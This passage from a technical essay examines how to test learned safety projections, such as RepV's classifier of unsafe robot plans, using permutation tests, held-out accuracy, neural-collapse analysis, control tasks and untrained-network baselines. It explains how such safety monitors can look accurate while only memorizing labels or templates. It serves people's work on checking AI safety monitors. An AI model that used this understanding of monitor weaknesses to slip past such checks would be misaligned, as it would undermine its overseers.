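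| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Training accuracy is practically the same for true and random labels, but test accuracy is clearly different. The networks also fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2 percent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. These networks had fewer weights per label than RepV. The small Inception network had about 33 per training picture, while RepV has nearly 500 per plan.

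Researchers still disagree about why networks that can fit anything often do well on new data. Classical theory guarantees that training error is close to the error on new data if the set of functions a method can choose from is limited enough. For large networks, the set is too large for this guarantee to be useful. A popular explanation is that training tends to pick a simple function among the many that fit. But Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to accurate prediction, and that the word "simplicity" hides an extra assumption. Without such a theorem, a large projection's perfect fit doesn't guarantee that it will work on new texts, so someone has to test it on them.

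### How chemists dealt with the same problem

Chemists and biologists ran into this problem with partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA). They may, for example, measure hundreds of substances in the blood of a few dozen patients and healthy people. PLS-DA uses the group labels to find weighted sums of the measurements that vary together with the labels as strongly as possible. Researchers then plot each person's position along the first few sums. The sums are a learned projection, though a linear one.

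Ruiz-Perez and colleagues generated random points, labelled them at random and applied PLS-DA, using sample-to-measurement ratios of 2:1, 1:2, 1:20 and 1:200. The two groups looked more separate as the number of measurements grew, but the error rates on points left out of the fitting were 0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48, about what guessing would give. The method readily found a perfect separation once there were at least twice as many measurements as samples. RepV's training data have nearly four times as many dimensions as plans.

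Many researchers in these fields now report a permutation test. They shuffle the labels among the samples and repeat the entire fitting procedure, including any choice of settings, perhaps 1,000 times. They then check how often the shuffled labels give a score at least as high as the real ones do. If none of 1,000 shuffles does, the p-value is about 0.001. Shuffling keeps the group sizes the same, so the test also accounts for the accuracy a method can get by always guessing the more common label.

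The choice of score matters, as *Stratum-specific serum metabolic reprogramming in Saanen goats with graded Brucella serological reactivity* illustrates. The study compared the blood of goats with different levels of antibodies against *Brucella* bacteria, and reported both R² and Q². R² measures the fit to the training data and is 1 for a perfect fit. Q² measures predictions for samples left out of the fitting, and is negative when those predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

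For goats with no antibodies and goats with high levels, R² was 0.99 and Q² was 0.84. In the permutation test, the estimates for labels unrelated to the real ones were 0.93 and −0.60. An R² of 0.93 on meaningless labels is severe overfitting, although the paper concludes that the model did not overfit. The large drop in Q² is the evidence for a real difference between the two groups. A plot of the fitted positions would have looked almost as convincing with shuffled labels.

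*Analysis of Metabolic Differences Between Marselan and Cabernet Sauvignon Grape Berries* used only three samples of each variety. PLS-DA fitted them perfectly, but Q² for unrelated labels stayed above zero, so the researchers moved the plots to an appendix and treated them as exploratory. Six samples are too few for this test anyway, because they can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways. Even if the real grouping scored best, a grouping picked at random would have at least a one in ten chance of scoring as well. The researchers then used a close variant of PLS-DA to pick out the substances that distinguish the grapes.

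A permutation test for RepV with 1,000 repetitions would take less than two and a half minutes, because shuffling the labels leaves the embeddings unchanged and training the projection takes 144 milliseconds.

### When chance gives less separation than the formula allows

The vectors of real texts may not be in general position. If two examples have identical vectors but different labels, no projection can separate them. RepV's plans cover a short list of maneuvers, such as parking or turning left, so some could be very similar. Near-copies still have different vectors, but separating them can require very large weights that training may not reach.

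Embeddings can also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. If the 400 plans lay in a flat 50-dimensional part of the 1,536-dimensional space, the table's row for 50 dimensions would apply, and probably no linear projection could separate random labels. The plans would have to span about 200 dimensions for half of all labellings to be linearly separable. A nonlinear projection does not have this limit, because the construction of Zhang and colleagues works for any set of distinct points.

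Even if a separating projection exists, a short training run may not find it. Zhang and colleagues found that learning starts more slowly with random labels, because at first the corrections for different examples do not point in a common direction. Once fitting starts, it is fast, and the total training time increases only by a small factor. But their AlexNet failed to learn random labels at all when they penalized large weights.

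RepV's training lasted only 200 updates, and shuffled labels could quite possibly still look mixed after that. If so, the separation of the real labels would be evidence of a pattern that is easier to learn than noise. Cover's formula can't settle this, because it counts the labellings that a boundary could separate, not those that a particular training run would. A permutation test with the same 200 updates would settle it.

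### What held-out accuracy rules out

Training labels alone often do not determine how to classify a new text. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit all the training labels put it in different groups. With 400 points in general position in 1,536 dimensions, every new point in general position with them is ambiguous. In a fixed 10-dimensional space, only about 2.6 percent of new points would be ambiguous for a typical separable labelling. The quality of a projection trained in the larger space therefore depends on which of the many perfect fits training reaches.

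Held-out accuracy directly estimates the probability of classifying a new example correctly. As Sterkenburg and colleagues spell out, this assumes that training and new examples are independent draws from the same distribution. A projection that has only memorized coin-toss labels will get about half of new coin-toss labels right. If a projection clearly beats the appropriate baseline on held-out texts, memorization alone can't explain the result.

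This holds only if the held-out texts are really new, because a memorized label also works for a near-copy of a training text. If researchers try many projections and keep the one with the best test score, they have used the test labels for training, so they need a separate, untouched set for the final score.

Yang and colleagues could have run this check on 400 further plans, which they collected from the same distribution as the training plans and used to convert distances in the projected space into probabilities. They report no accuracy for these plans, although that accuracy would have been much more informative than a plot of the training plans. The projection and its boundary were already fixed, so if the labels had been coin tosses, the probability of getting at least 95 percent of the 400 right would have been about 10⁻⁸⁷. Their plot of plans for the indoor robot and the drone is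 also better evidence than the training plot, because training did not use the labels of those plans.

A projection with high held-out accuracy may still have memorized some of its training labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks learned every training label, including the wrong ones, but also learned enough of the real pattern to beat chance on test images. Test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

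Held-out accuracy also doesn't show which pattern a projection has learned. For example, the network that told stars from moons did so by their location. A projection can even predict random labels on new texts if the labels follow a rule, such as giving each word one random label. Control tasks are based on this idea.

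## What training does to the shape of the two groups

In plots of trained projections, safe and unsafe examples often form two small, dense clusters with a gap between them. The usual losses keep drawing examples with the same label together long after a boundary separates the groups, so with enough training, almost any two labels would give two tight clusters. Tight clusters are therefore weak evidence that the projection has found something all unsafe texts share.

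### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network has classified every training example correctly, because the cross-entropy loss is still above zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied how this late stage changes the vectors that a network passes to its final linear classifier. They trained three types of image network on seven datasets and found the same four changes throughout:

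1. The vectors of each class gather at the class average.
2. The class averages become equally far from the overall average and spread out at the largest equal angles possible.
3. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class averages.
4. The classifier comes to choose whichever class has the nearest average.

They called the combination neural collapse. (Model collapse is something else, namely the decline of generative models trained on their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains.)

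Papyan and colleagues measured the first change with the formula

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C.

The within-class covariance matrix Σ_W measures how examples scatter around their own class average, and the between-class covariance matrix Σ_B measures how the class averages scatter around the overall average. † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of the inverse for matrices that don't have one. Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and C is the number of classes. A value near zero means that the scatter within classes is tiny compared with the distances between class averages.

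For two classes of equal size, the formula reduces to 2σ²/D², where D is the distance between the two class averages and σ is the standard deviation within classes along the line joining those averages. If D is 4 and σ is 1, the measure is 0.125. If training shrinks σ to 0.2, the measure falls to 0.005.

With only two classes, then, the measure leaves out scatter in every direction except the one between the class averages. In a 10-dimensional space like RepV's, examples could have a standard deviation of 1 in each of the other nine directions, and the measure would still be 0.005. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a simpler ratio that counts all directions: the average squared distance of examples from their class average, divided by the average squared distance of the class averages from the overall average.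 In this example, that ratio is about 2.3, which is far from collapse. The simpler ratio is better to report for safety projections.

Collapse can also be partial. It starts before the training error reaches zero and continues gradually afterward, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes. RepV's training lasted only 200 updates, so its clusters have probably only partly collapsed.

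### Why the loss is lowest at two points

For two classes and cross-entropy, a short argument shows why the clusters tighten. Suppose projected vectors can have at most some length ρ. The loss of an unsafe example falls as its score w·z + b rises. Among all the allowed vectors z, exactly one gives the highest score, namely the vector of length ρ that points the same way as w. The loss is therefore lowest when every unsafe example is at that point and every safe example is at the opposite point. Nothing in this argument depends on what the examples are about. (Without a limit on length, the loss has no lowest value, because moving the points farther out always reduces it.)

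*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proved a general version for any number of classes K. Both cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss are lowest exactly when each class sits on its own corner of a regular simplex centered on the origin. A regular simplex is a set of points all equally far from each other. For two classes it is a pair of opposite points, for three a triangle, and for four a tetrahedron. The proof assumes that the classes are equally large, that the space has at least K − 1 dimensions, and that the encoder is powerful enough to put each training example anywhere.

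The contrastive loss on pairs also pushes all examples in a class toward a single point, while the triplet loss can reach zero with the examples in each class still spread out.

RepV's projection outputs 10 numbers, which could describe a plan in some detail. If the projection collapsed fully, every plan would land on one of two points, and the 10 numbers would hold at most one bit of information. That bit would be the label the plan had received, which was already available during training.

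Real networks get close to this arrangement. Graf and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with the supervised contrastive loss, and after 100,000 steps the loss was within 0.03 percent of its theoretical minimum. Cross-entropy left the clusters somewhat looser. A network's design can limit how far apart the classes get. Many networks end by replacing negative numbers with zero, so no two vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. Two fully collapsed classes would then sit at right angles as seen from the origin, instead of at opposite points.

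### The same picture from random labels

Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can fit random labels. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) examined what the vectors look like when this happens. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained networks of several widths. Wider networks made fewer training errors and collapsed more strongly. Networks wide enough to memorize all the labels arranged the images in tight, maximally separated clusters, even though the images in a cluster had nothing in common except a random label.

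Their mathematical model helps explain why. It assumes that training can set the vectors before the final classifier to any values, because a large network can produce almost any vectors. The loss then depends on the labels, the vectors and the classifier's weights, but not on the images, so the best arrangement can't depend on whether the labels fit the images.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that this model has no other arrangement where training can get stuck. Wherever the gradient of the loss is zero, either the classes have collapsed onto a simplex or moving in some direction still lowers the loss. The proof assumes classes of equal size, more dimensions than classes, and penalties on large weights and vectors. The model describes large networks best, and the narrower networks in the experiment collapsed less.

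Two tight clusters of training examples are no better evidence than the perfect separation discussed earlier, because a flexible projection produces both even when the labels are meaningless.

### Collapse on training examples and on new ones

Papyan and colleagues see collapse as beneficial. In 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy on test images was higher at the end of training than when the training error first reached zero. The median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and on ImageNet two of the three networks got worse. Other properties of the networks also changed during this time, so these results do not show that collapse caused the gains.

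Hui and colleagues compared training images with test images and found that only the training images collapsed. In one experiment, as they increased the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the training clusters became looser, the test clusters became tighter, and accuracy on the test images rose. They note that they stopped training at a finite time and would expect all the training clusters to shrink to points eventually.

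A network can collapse perfectly on its training data and give random answers on everything else. Zhu and colleagues trained the same network with three optimization methods. All three led to collapse, but accuracy on test images differed notably.

Tight clusters are more impressive when the examples are held out, but they are still easy to produce. Hui and colleagues describe adding a step to a finished classifier so that it outputs (1, 0) when the decision is "safe" and (0, 1) when it is "unsafe". Every new text then lands on one of these two points, even if the classifier gets it wrong. A plot of held-out texts is therefore informative only if it shows their true labels, so that readers can count how many are in the wrong cluster.

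Researchers disagree about how complete collapse is in practice. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that the feature layers of trained networks do not support the hypothesis that each class shrinks to a point. Hui and colleagues also found that even the training clusters kept a noticeable width in some networks. Full collapse is best seen as a limit that training approaches at a speed that depends on the network, the data and the loss.

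### How long the fit takes

Training on random labels can produce the same final arrangement as training on meaningful ones, but the amount of training needed can be very different. Graf and colleagues assigned random labels to a growing share of the training images and counted the steps until the network made no training errors. With cross-entropy, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the share of random labels. With the supervised contrastive loss, it grew much faster. On CIFAR-10, the network did not reach zero errors in the steps available once more than 80 percent of the labels were random.

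Graf and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of conditions that a wrong label creates. Cross-entropy scores each example separately, so a picture of a frog labeled "truck" adds one difficult case. The supervised contrastive loss compares examples in pairs, so the network has to place the frog picture close to every truck picture in the batch. The number of pairs grows with the square of the class size, so 10 examples with the same label form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950.

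Developers of a safety projection could report this kind of evidence with little extra work, by recording how many updates the projection needs to fit the real labels and how many it needs to fit shuffled ones. If the real labels take far fewer, they follow a pattern that is easier to learn than noise, which the final plot can't show. The difference should be clearer with a contrastive loss than with the cross-entropy loss that RepV uses. But a quick fit does not identify the pattern, since labels that followed the length of the text would also be quick to fit.

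### How differences within a class disappear

A single label often covers several kinds of example, and collapse can remove the differences between them, which researchers call *class collapse*. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with ten kinds of image, five labeled "animals" and five labeled "objects". If every new image lands on one of two points, a classifier that sees only those points can't distinguish the five kinds that share a point, so its accuracy on the ten kinds is at most 20 percent.

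Collapse on the training data does not settle whether a projection also loses these differences on new data. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied this question in a simple model where each example is a sum of features and noise:

x = yφ₁v₁ + (sφ₂ + μ)v₂ + ρφₖvₖ + ξ.

The v's are perpendicular directions and the φ's are the strengths of the features. In the paper's illustration, y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, s is 1 for fluffy animals and −1 for others, and ρ describes something irrelevant, such as a background of grass or forest. The number μ is the average of the fluffiness feature, and ξ is noise. The training labels give only the class y, not the subclass s.

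The projection is linear, f(x) = Wx + b, and is trained with a variant of the supervised contrastive loss. The length of the vector Wv₂ measures how much subclass information the projection keeps. If the length is zero, fluffiness has no effect on where the projection places an animal.

Xue and colleagues show that every projection with the lowest possible loss puts all training examples of a class on one point. Their first theorem is that some of these projections still preserve enough subclass information in new examples for a linear classifier to identify the subclass almost perfectly. There are many more dimensions than training examples, so the projection can do anything along many directions without changing the training loss. Because of the noise, some of these directions overlap slightly with the subclass feature.

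Another theorem concerns the projection with the smallest weights among those that minimize the loss. When μ is zero, this projection has Wv₂ = 0, because preserving fluffiness would make the weights larger without lowering the loss. No linear classifier can then identify the subclass of new examples better than chance. When μ is not zero, a little information about the subclass can remain, but it shrinks with more training data.

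Whether new examples collapse therefore depends on which of the many best solutions training reaches, which the loss formula alone can't determine. Xue and colleagues also proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, learns the subclass early if μ is large enough. In a simulation with two classes and two subclasses, the four groups of new examples were well separated after 45 passes through the data, but the two groups within each class later merged.

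The same thing happened in a real network. Xue and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of 100 kinds of things sorted into 20 broader groups, using only the 20 group labels. At various stages of training, they tested how well a linear classifier could identify the 100 kinds from the network's vectors. Accuracy on the 100 kinds rose for about 200 passes through the training data and then fell to a low level, while accuracy on the 20 groups never fell. They suspect that the cause is gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions, but they have not proved this last step.

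A projection could keep separating safe from unsafe texts accurately while losing the differences among the unsafe ones. Stopping training early can preserve those differences. RepV made only 10 training passes over its plans, so it may still separate kinds of plan that longer training would merge.

### Ways to keep the differences

Researchers have tried to prevent class collapse by adding a second loss that does not use the labels, often a self-supervised contrastive loss. This loss draws together altered copies of the same picture, such as two crops of one photograph, and pushes different pictures apart. When Xue and colleagues gave such a loss a weight of 0.2 and the supervised loss 0.8, accuracy on the 100 kinds in CIFAR-100 rose from 26 to 41 percent.

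In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested a variant that pushes apart only pictures of the same class. They found that spreading out a class is not enough to keep similar pictures together. This loss stays the same if two pictures in a class swap places, so frogs and horses could end up mixed within a well-spread "animal" group. They therefore also used altered copies of the pictures and added an autoencoder. This network compresses each picture into a short vector and rebuilds the picture from it, so the vector has to retain details that the labels leave out.

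The table shows how well a linear classifier could identify the finer kinds after training with only the coarse labels. For CIFAR-10, the two coarse labels were "animal" and "vehicle".

| Training method | CIFAR-10: 2 labels, then 10 kinds | CIFAR-100: 20 labels, then 100 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive loss | 51.8% | 56.1% |
| Self-supervised loss, no labels | 77.6% | 60.5% |
| Supervised loss plus spreading within classes | 77.1% | 58.7% |
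| Supervised loss plus spreading and autoencoder | 79.1% | 65.0% |

Training with the supervised loss alone preserved less about the finer kinds than training without labels. It lost much more with 2 labels than with 20, which Chen and colleagues attribute to classes collapsing more easily when there are fewer of them. Safety projections usually have only two classes. Still, 51.8 percent is far above the 20 percent that full collapse would allow, so a good deal of detail survived even in the worst case.

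Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much of the self-supervised loss is needed. They give it a weight of α and the supervised loss a weight of 1 − α. For two classes with n examples each, their theorem says that the best arrangement avoids class collapse if and only if

α > (2n − 1 + e^(2/τ)) / (n + n·e^(2/τ)),

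where τ is the temperature. In their experiments on real images, n was the number of examples per class in each batch. With 10 of each label and a temperature of 0.1, α has to be above about 0.10. At a temperature of 1, it has to be above 0.31. The theorem assumes a space with at least 2n − 1 dimensions, although experiments with fewer dimensions agreed with the theory.

They also show that greater separation between classes limits the variety within them. If all projected vectors have length one, the average variance within classes plus the variance between classes can't exceed 1. For two classes of equal size, the variance between them is D²/4, where D is the distance between their averages. At the maximum distance of 2, the variance between classes is 1, which leaves no variance within either class. At a distance of 1.6, it is 0.64, which leaves at most 0.36 within classes. So in a projection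 that scales its vectors to length one, as CRAFT's does, safe and unsafe texts can be very far apart only if most differences among the unsafe texts have disappeared.

Moderate variety worked better than either extreme when Lee and colleagues trained a network on 100 kinds of photograph and tested it on 11 other image collections. Average accuracy was 68.0 percent when the classes had almost collapsed, 69.1 percent with moderate variety, and 63.1 percent when training used no labels, which kept the most variety.

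Near-collapse thus lowered performance by only about one percentage point, but this probably understates the loss for safety projections. Lee and colleagues measured collapse in the output of a small projection, then discarded the projection and tested the layer before it, which may have kept details that the output had lost. Methods that use the projected space itself, such as RepV, have only the collapsed output.

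Lee and colleagues also criticize Chen and colleagues' spreading loss. On its own, this loss can reach its minimum when examples of the same class are farther apart than examples of different classes, so they recommend the ordinary self-supervised loss instead. Chen and colleagues' results do not clearly support this advice. With 2 labels on CIFAR-10, adding the ordinary loss gave 77.6 percent and adding the spreading loss gave 77.1 percent. With 20 labels on CIFAR-100, the ordinary loss gave 55.7 percent and the spreading loss gave 58.7 percent.

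### One "unsafe" label for several kinds of harm

These experiments used images and simulated data, so applying their results to safety projections is an inference. Suppose the label "unsafe" covers equal numbers of requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm. If the projection collapsed fully, even on new texts, all three kinds would land on the same point. Someone who had only the projected vectors would have to guess which kind a request was, and would be right a third of the time. They also couldn't tell how serious the request was. A filter that only blocks requests wouldn't need this information, but a system that should refuse to help with fraud and offer support to someone at risk of self-harm would.

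The single cluster would also not be evidence that the model represents fraud, weapons and self-harm with one concept of harm. Suppose the model represents harmless requests near (0, 0), fraud near (5, 0), weapons near (−3, 4) and self-harm near (−3, −4). The three kinds of harm lie in different directions from the harmless requests, and no straight line can separate all three from them. But the nonlinear projection x² + y² maps the harmless requests to about 0 and all three kinds of harm to about 25. The three kinds of harm form one "unsafe" cluster in the new space because they had the same label in training. If somebody had labeled recipes, tax questions and football reports "unsafe", a flexible enough projection could have grouped those together too.

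The specialized boundaries that SaP learned suggest that language models represent different kinds of harm differently. A projection that mapped kidnapping, sexual content and bullying to a single point would discard differences present in the model's vectors.

Researchers could check for this with the kind of test Chen and colleagues used on images. They would label held-out unsafe texts by kind of harm, then fit one simple classifier to the original vectors and another to the projected ones. If only the classifier fit to the original vectors could identify the kind of harm, the projection would have made the unsafe texts look like a single group. If neither classifier could, the kinds might already have been close together in the original space, which would be better evidence for a shared concept.

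RepV's "unsafe" cluster also mixes plans that o1-mini wrongly rejected with plans it wrongly accepted. If the projection collapsed fully, a plan's position within that cluster would not indicate whether the robot was about to break a rule.

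## Control tasks for a safety projection

A projection could classify 95 percent of new prompts correctly by relying on a memorized pattern, even if none of those prompts were in the training data. If most of the chemistry prompts in the training data were unsafe, a projection that only recognizes chemistry will also do well on new chemistry prompts. A control task measures how accurate a projection could be through this kind of recognition alone. Its labels depend on a feature such as the topic but are otherwise random.

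### A random tag for every word

The method comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked why probes predict parts of speech so accurately from a language model's vectors. The vectors might represent parts of speech, or they might only identify the word, in which case the probe could learn each word's usual tag from its training data.

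Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. Their text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If they drew the adverb tag for "dog", it was tagged as an adverb in every sentence. They drew common tags more often than rare ones, so that each tag was about as frequent in the control task as in the real data.

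These tags have no grammatical meaning, but a probe can still predict them in new sentences by identifying which word a vector stands for and memorizing that word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that did not occur in training, so its highest possible accuracy is the share of words in the test sentences that did occur in training, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

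| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the network with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe's 97.2 percent is better evidence, because that probe reached only 71.2 percent on the random tags, where it had to rely on recognizing words.

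Dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step (here 40 percent), is a popular way to keep probes from overfitting. It did not make the network more selective, which makes sense because a memorized tag for each word also works on the test sentences, so a probe that uses it isn't overfitting in the usual sense. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did help, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also helped, as did penalizing large weights at the right setting.

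Selectivity can also be negative. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned to point always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Because the control task was easier, a network with one hidden layer got 93.0 percent on it and 92.3 percent on the real task, for a selectivity of −0.7.

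### From words to safety prompts

A control task for safety data can use a prompt's template, topic or source in place of the word. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 templates such as "How do I build ___ at home?" From each template, 16 prompts go into the training data and 4 into the test data. A projection trained on the real labels classifies 95 percent of the 200 test prompts correctly.

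If we shuffle the labels prompt by prompt and retrain the projection, it will get only about 50 percent on the test prompts, as any projection would, even if it fits all 800 training prompts. The gap between 95 and 50 percent rules out chance, but it doesn't distinguish a projection that detects harm from one that recognizes templates.

A template-level control does this better. It gives each template one random label, shared by all 20 of its prompts, so a projection that distinguishes templates can predict the labels of test prompts. If the projection gets 90 percent of them right, its selectivity is 95 − 90 = 5 percentage points.

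A selectivity of 5 shows that the projection can recognize templates, but not that it did so to learn the real labels. Recognizing templates would have helped only as far as the real labels follow them. Researchers can measure this without any vectors by using a lookup table that gives each test prompt the most common training label of its template. If every template has equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the table is about 50 percent accurate, and template recognition alone can't explain the projection's 95 percent accuracy. If the table is 94 percent accurate, template recognition could explain nearly all of the projection's accuracy. Researchers should report the table's accuracy next to the selectivity.

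The result also depends on how they run the control:

- **Class balance.** If a coin toss decides the label of each of 50 templates, one label will get 30 or more templates about one time in five. A projection could then get at least 60 percent by always giving that label. Picking exactly 25 templates at random to be "unsafe" avoids this. If the templates differ in size, researchers can redraw the labels until the share of unsafe prompts is close to the real one.
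- **Retraining.** The projector and the boundary both have to start again from random weights, with the same settings and number of updates. Suppose somebody keeps the projector from the real task and refits only the boundary. That projector may already have collapsed each class and lost the differences between templates. Accuracy on the control task would then be low, and selectivity high, for a reason that has nothing to do with how well a new projector could learn templates.
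- **Repetition.** A single draw can be unusually easy, for example if the templates labeled "unsafe" happen to resemble each other. It is better to train on perhaps 100 draws and report the average and the spread.

A control task should group prompts by something the real labels might correlate with, such as their source, and it should use more than a few groups. If the prompts come from only two sources, the only balanced control task is to tell those sources apart.

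Yang and colleagues could use the 15 wordings of their rules as groups, with about 27 training plans each. If o1-mini makes most of its mistakes on one or two rules, a projection could do well by detecting rationales about those rules. The wordings or the maneuvers make better groups than the five underlying formulas, because there are only 10 ways to split five formulas into sets of two and three.

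### Two controls for one suspected shortcut

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) is a good current template for such controls, although it studied correct answers rather than safety. Mehrafarin and Konstas had two language models write out their reasoning before answering questions. They copied the internal vector at each step of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the vector.

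Vectors from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by estimating a vector's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to check for this. The first gives all vectors at the same position one random label, as Hewitt and Liang gave one tag to all occurrences of a word. The second shuffles the real labels among the vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its real success rate, but the vectors that count as successes are random.

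The table shows the AUC, averaged over 25 tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The first control shows that the probe can recognize positions to some extent. The second shows how much recognizing them helps with the real labels, which turns out to be very little. Real labels beat the shuffled ones in all 50 combinations of task and model, so position can't explain the probes' success. (The margin was tiny for one task in Qwen, where the real probe itself was barely above chance.)

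The same shuffle could be done within each template. Each template would keep its share of unsafe prompts, but the labels would no longer depend on the rest of the prompt. If a projection trained on these labels did almost as well as one trained on the real labels, templates could explain most of the real projection's accuracy. This control serves the purposes of both the random template labels and the lookup table, so it is the better choice if there is time for only one control.

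Mehrafarin and Konstas also kept all vectors from each question together, in either the training data or the test data, because vectors from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other. They trained the control probes the same way as the real ones, with the same penalty on large weights.

They dropped the first control when they tested probes on tasks outside the training data, because random position labels for one task are unrelated to those for another. Similarly, a template-level control with random labels is useless when all the test templates are new, because every projection would score at chance. This problem applies to RepV's drone results wherever the rule has no counterpart in the training data.

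### An untrained network as a baseline

Another control is to keep the real labels but train the same probe or projection on vectors from a network of the same design with random weights. If safe and unsafe prompts are still separable, the separation must come from the text itself, for example from which words occur.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make this comparison routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In a similar example from the paper, a simple probe on a BERT model whose weights were all random did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

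An untrained network can score close to a trained one on interpretability tests. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes were 94 percent accurate on the vectors of a trained language model and 84 percent on those of a randomly initialized version. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for trained and randomized models on an automatic measure of how well short descriptions fit a model's internal features.

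Maruyama and Pace ran the comparison on safety labels using Olmo 3 7B, an open model with saved versions available from throughout its training. In 39 of these versions, they scored new prompts along the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, separately for seven kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime.

The AUC was already about 0.9 or higher close to initialization, when the model had learned almost nothing, and it stayed near the maximum. They had expected it to rise during training. They attribute the high early AUC to a few predictive words. When they had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUC for early versions of the model fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

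They also tested harmful prompts against harmless ones with the same structure, made by replacing only the harmful content. On these, the randomly initialized model scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and the scores generally rose with training. The finished model therefore seems to represent something about harm that the untrained one doesn't, but the original test could not have shown this. (The report is exploratory, and an automatic filter on the forum LessWrong rejected it, so it deserves less weight than the other studies here. The code is public, so others can check the figures.)

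Some kinds of structure do not appear in untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for small sets of dimensions that pick out one kind of word. Average scores were between 0.76 and 0.84 in three recent trained models, and between 0.60 and 0.68 in the same models with random weights. In two of the randomized models, none of the 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

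The comparison needs more than one random network, because some will do better than others by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a statistical test, like a permutation test with random networks instead of shuffled labels. If the trained network beats all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, which is below 0.05. Researchers can also randomize only some of the layers, for example by keeping the trained word embeddings and randomizing everything above them to test whether the information was already in the embeddings.

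Outsiders can't run this control on RepV's text encoder, text-embedding-3-small, because OpenAI doesn't release its weights. A rough substitute would be to train the projection on word counts from each plan and rationale. If this projection did about as well as RepV on new plans, the encoder's training would have contributed little to the separation.

### A learned projection that beat its baselines

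Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the structural probe, a learned projection for grammar, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, and included an untrained network as a comparison. They used the probe to test whether language models represent parse trees, which link each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", one link joins "chef" and "was", while the adjacent words "store" and "was" are four links apart.

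Hewitt and Manning trained a matrix B so that the squared distance between two projected words,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

would be close to the number of links between them. Like metric learning on safety labels, this uses the correct answers to arrange the space, so they measured how many links the projection recovered in new sentences. They also trained the same kind of projection on simpler vectors for comparison.

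| Source of the tree | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next, without any vectors | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% |
| Weighted averages of those vectors over the sentence | 51.7% |
| Those vectors after an untrained network layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

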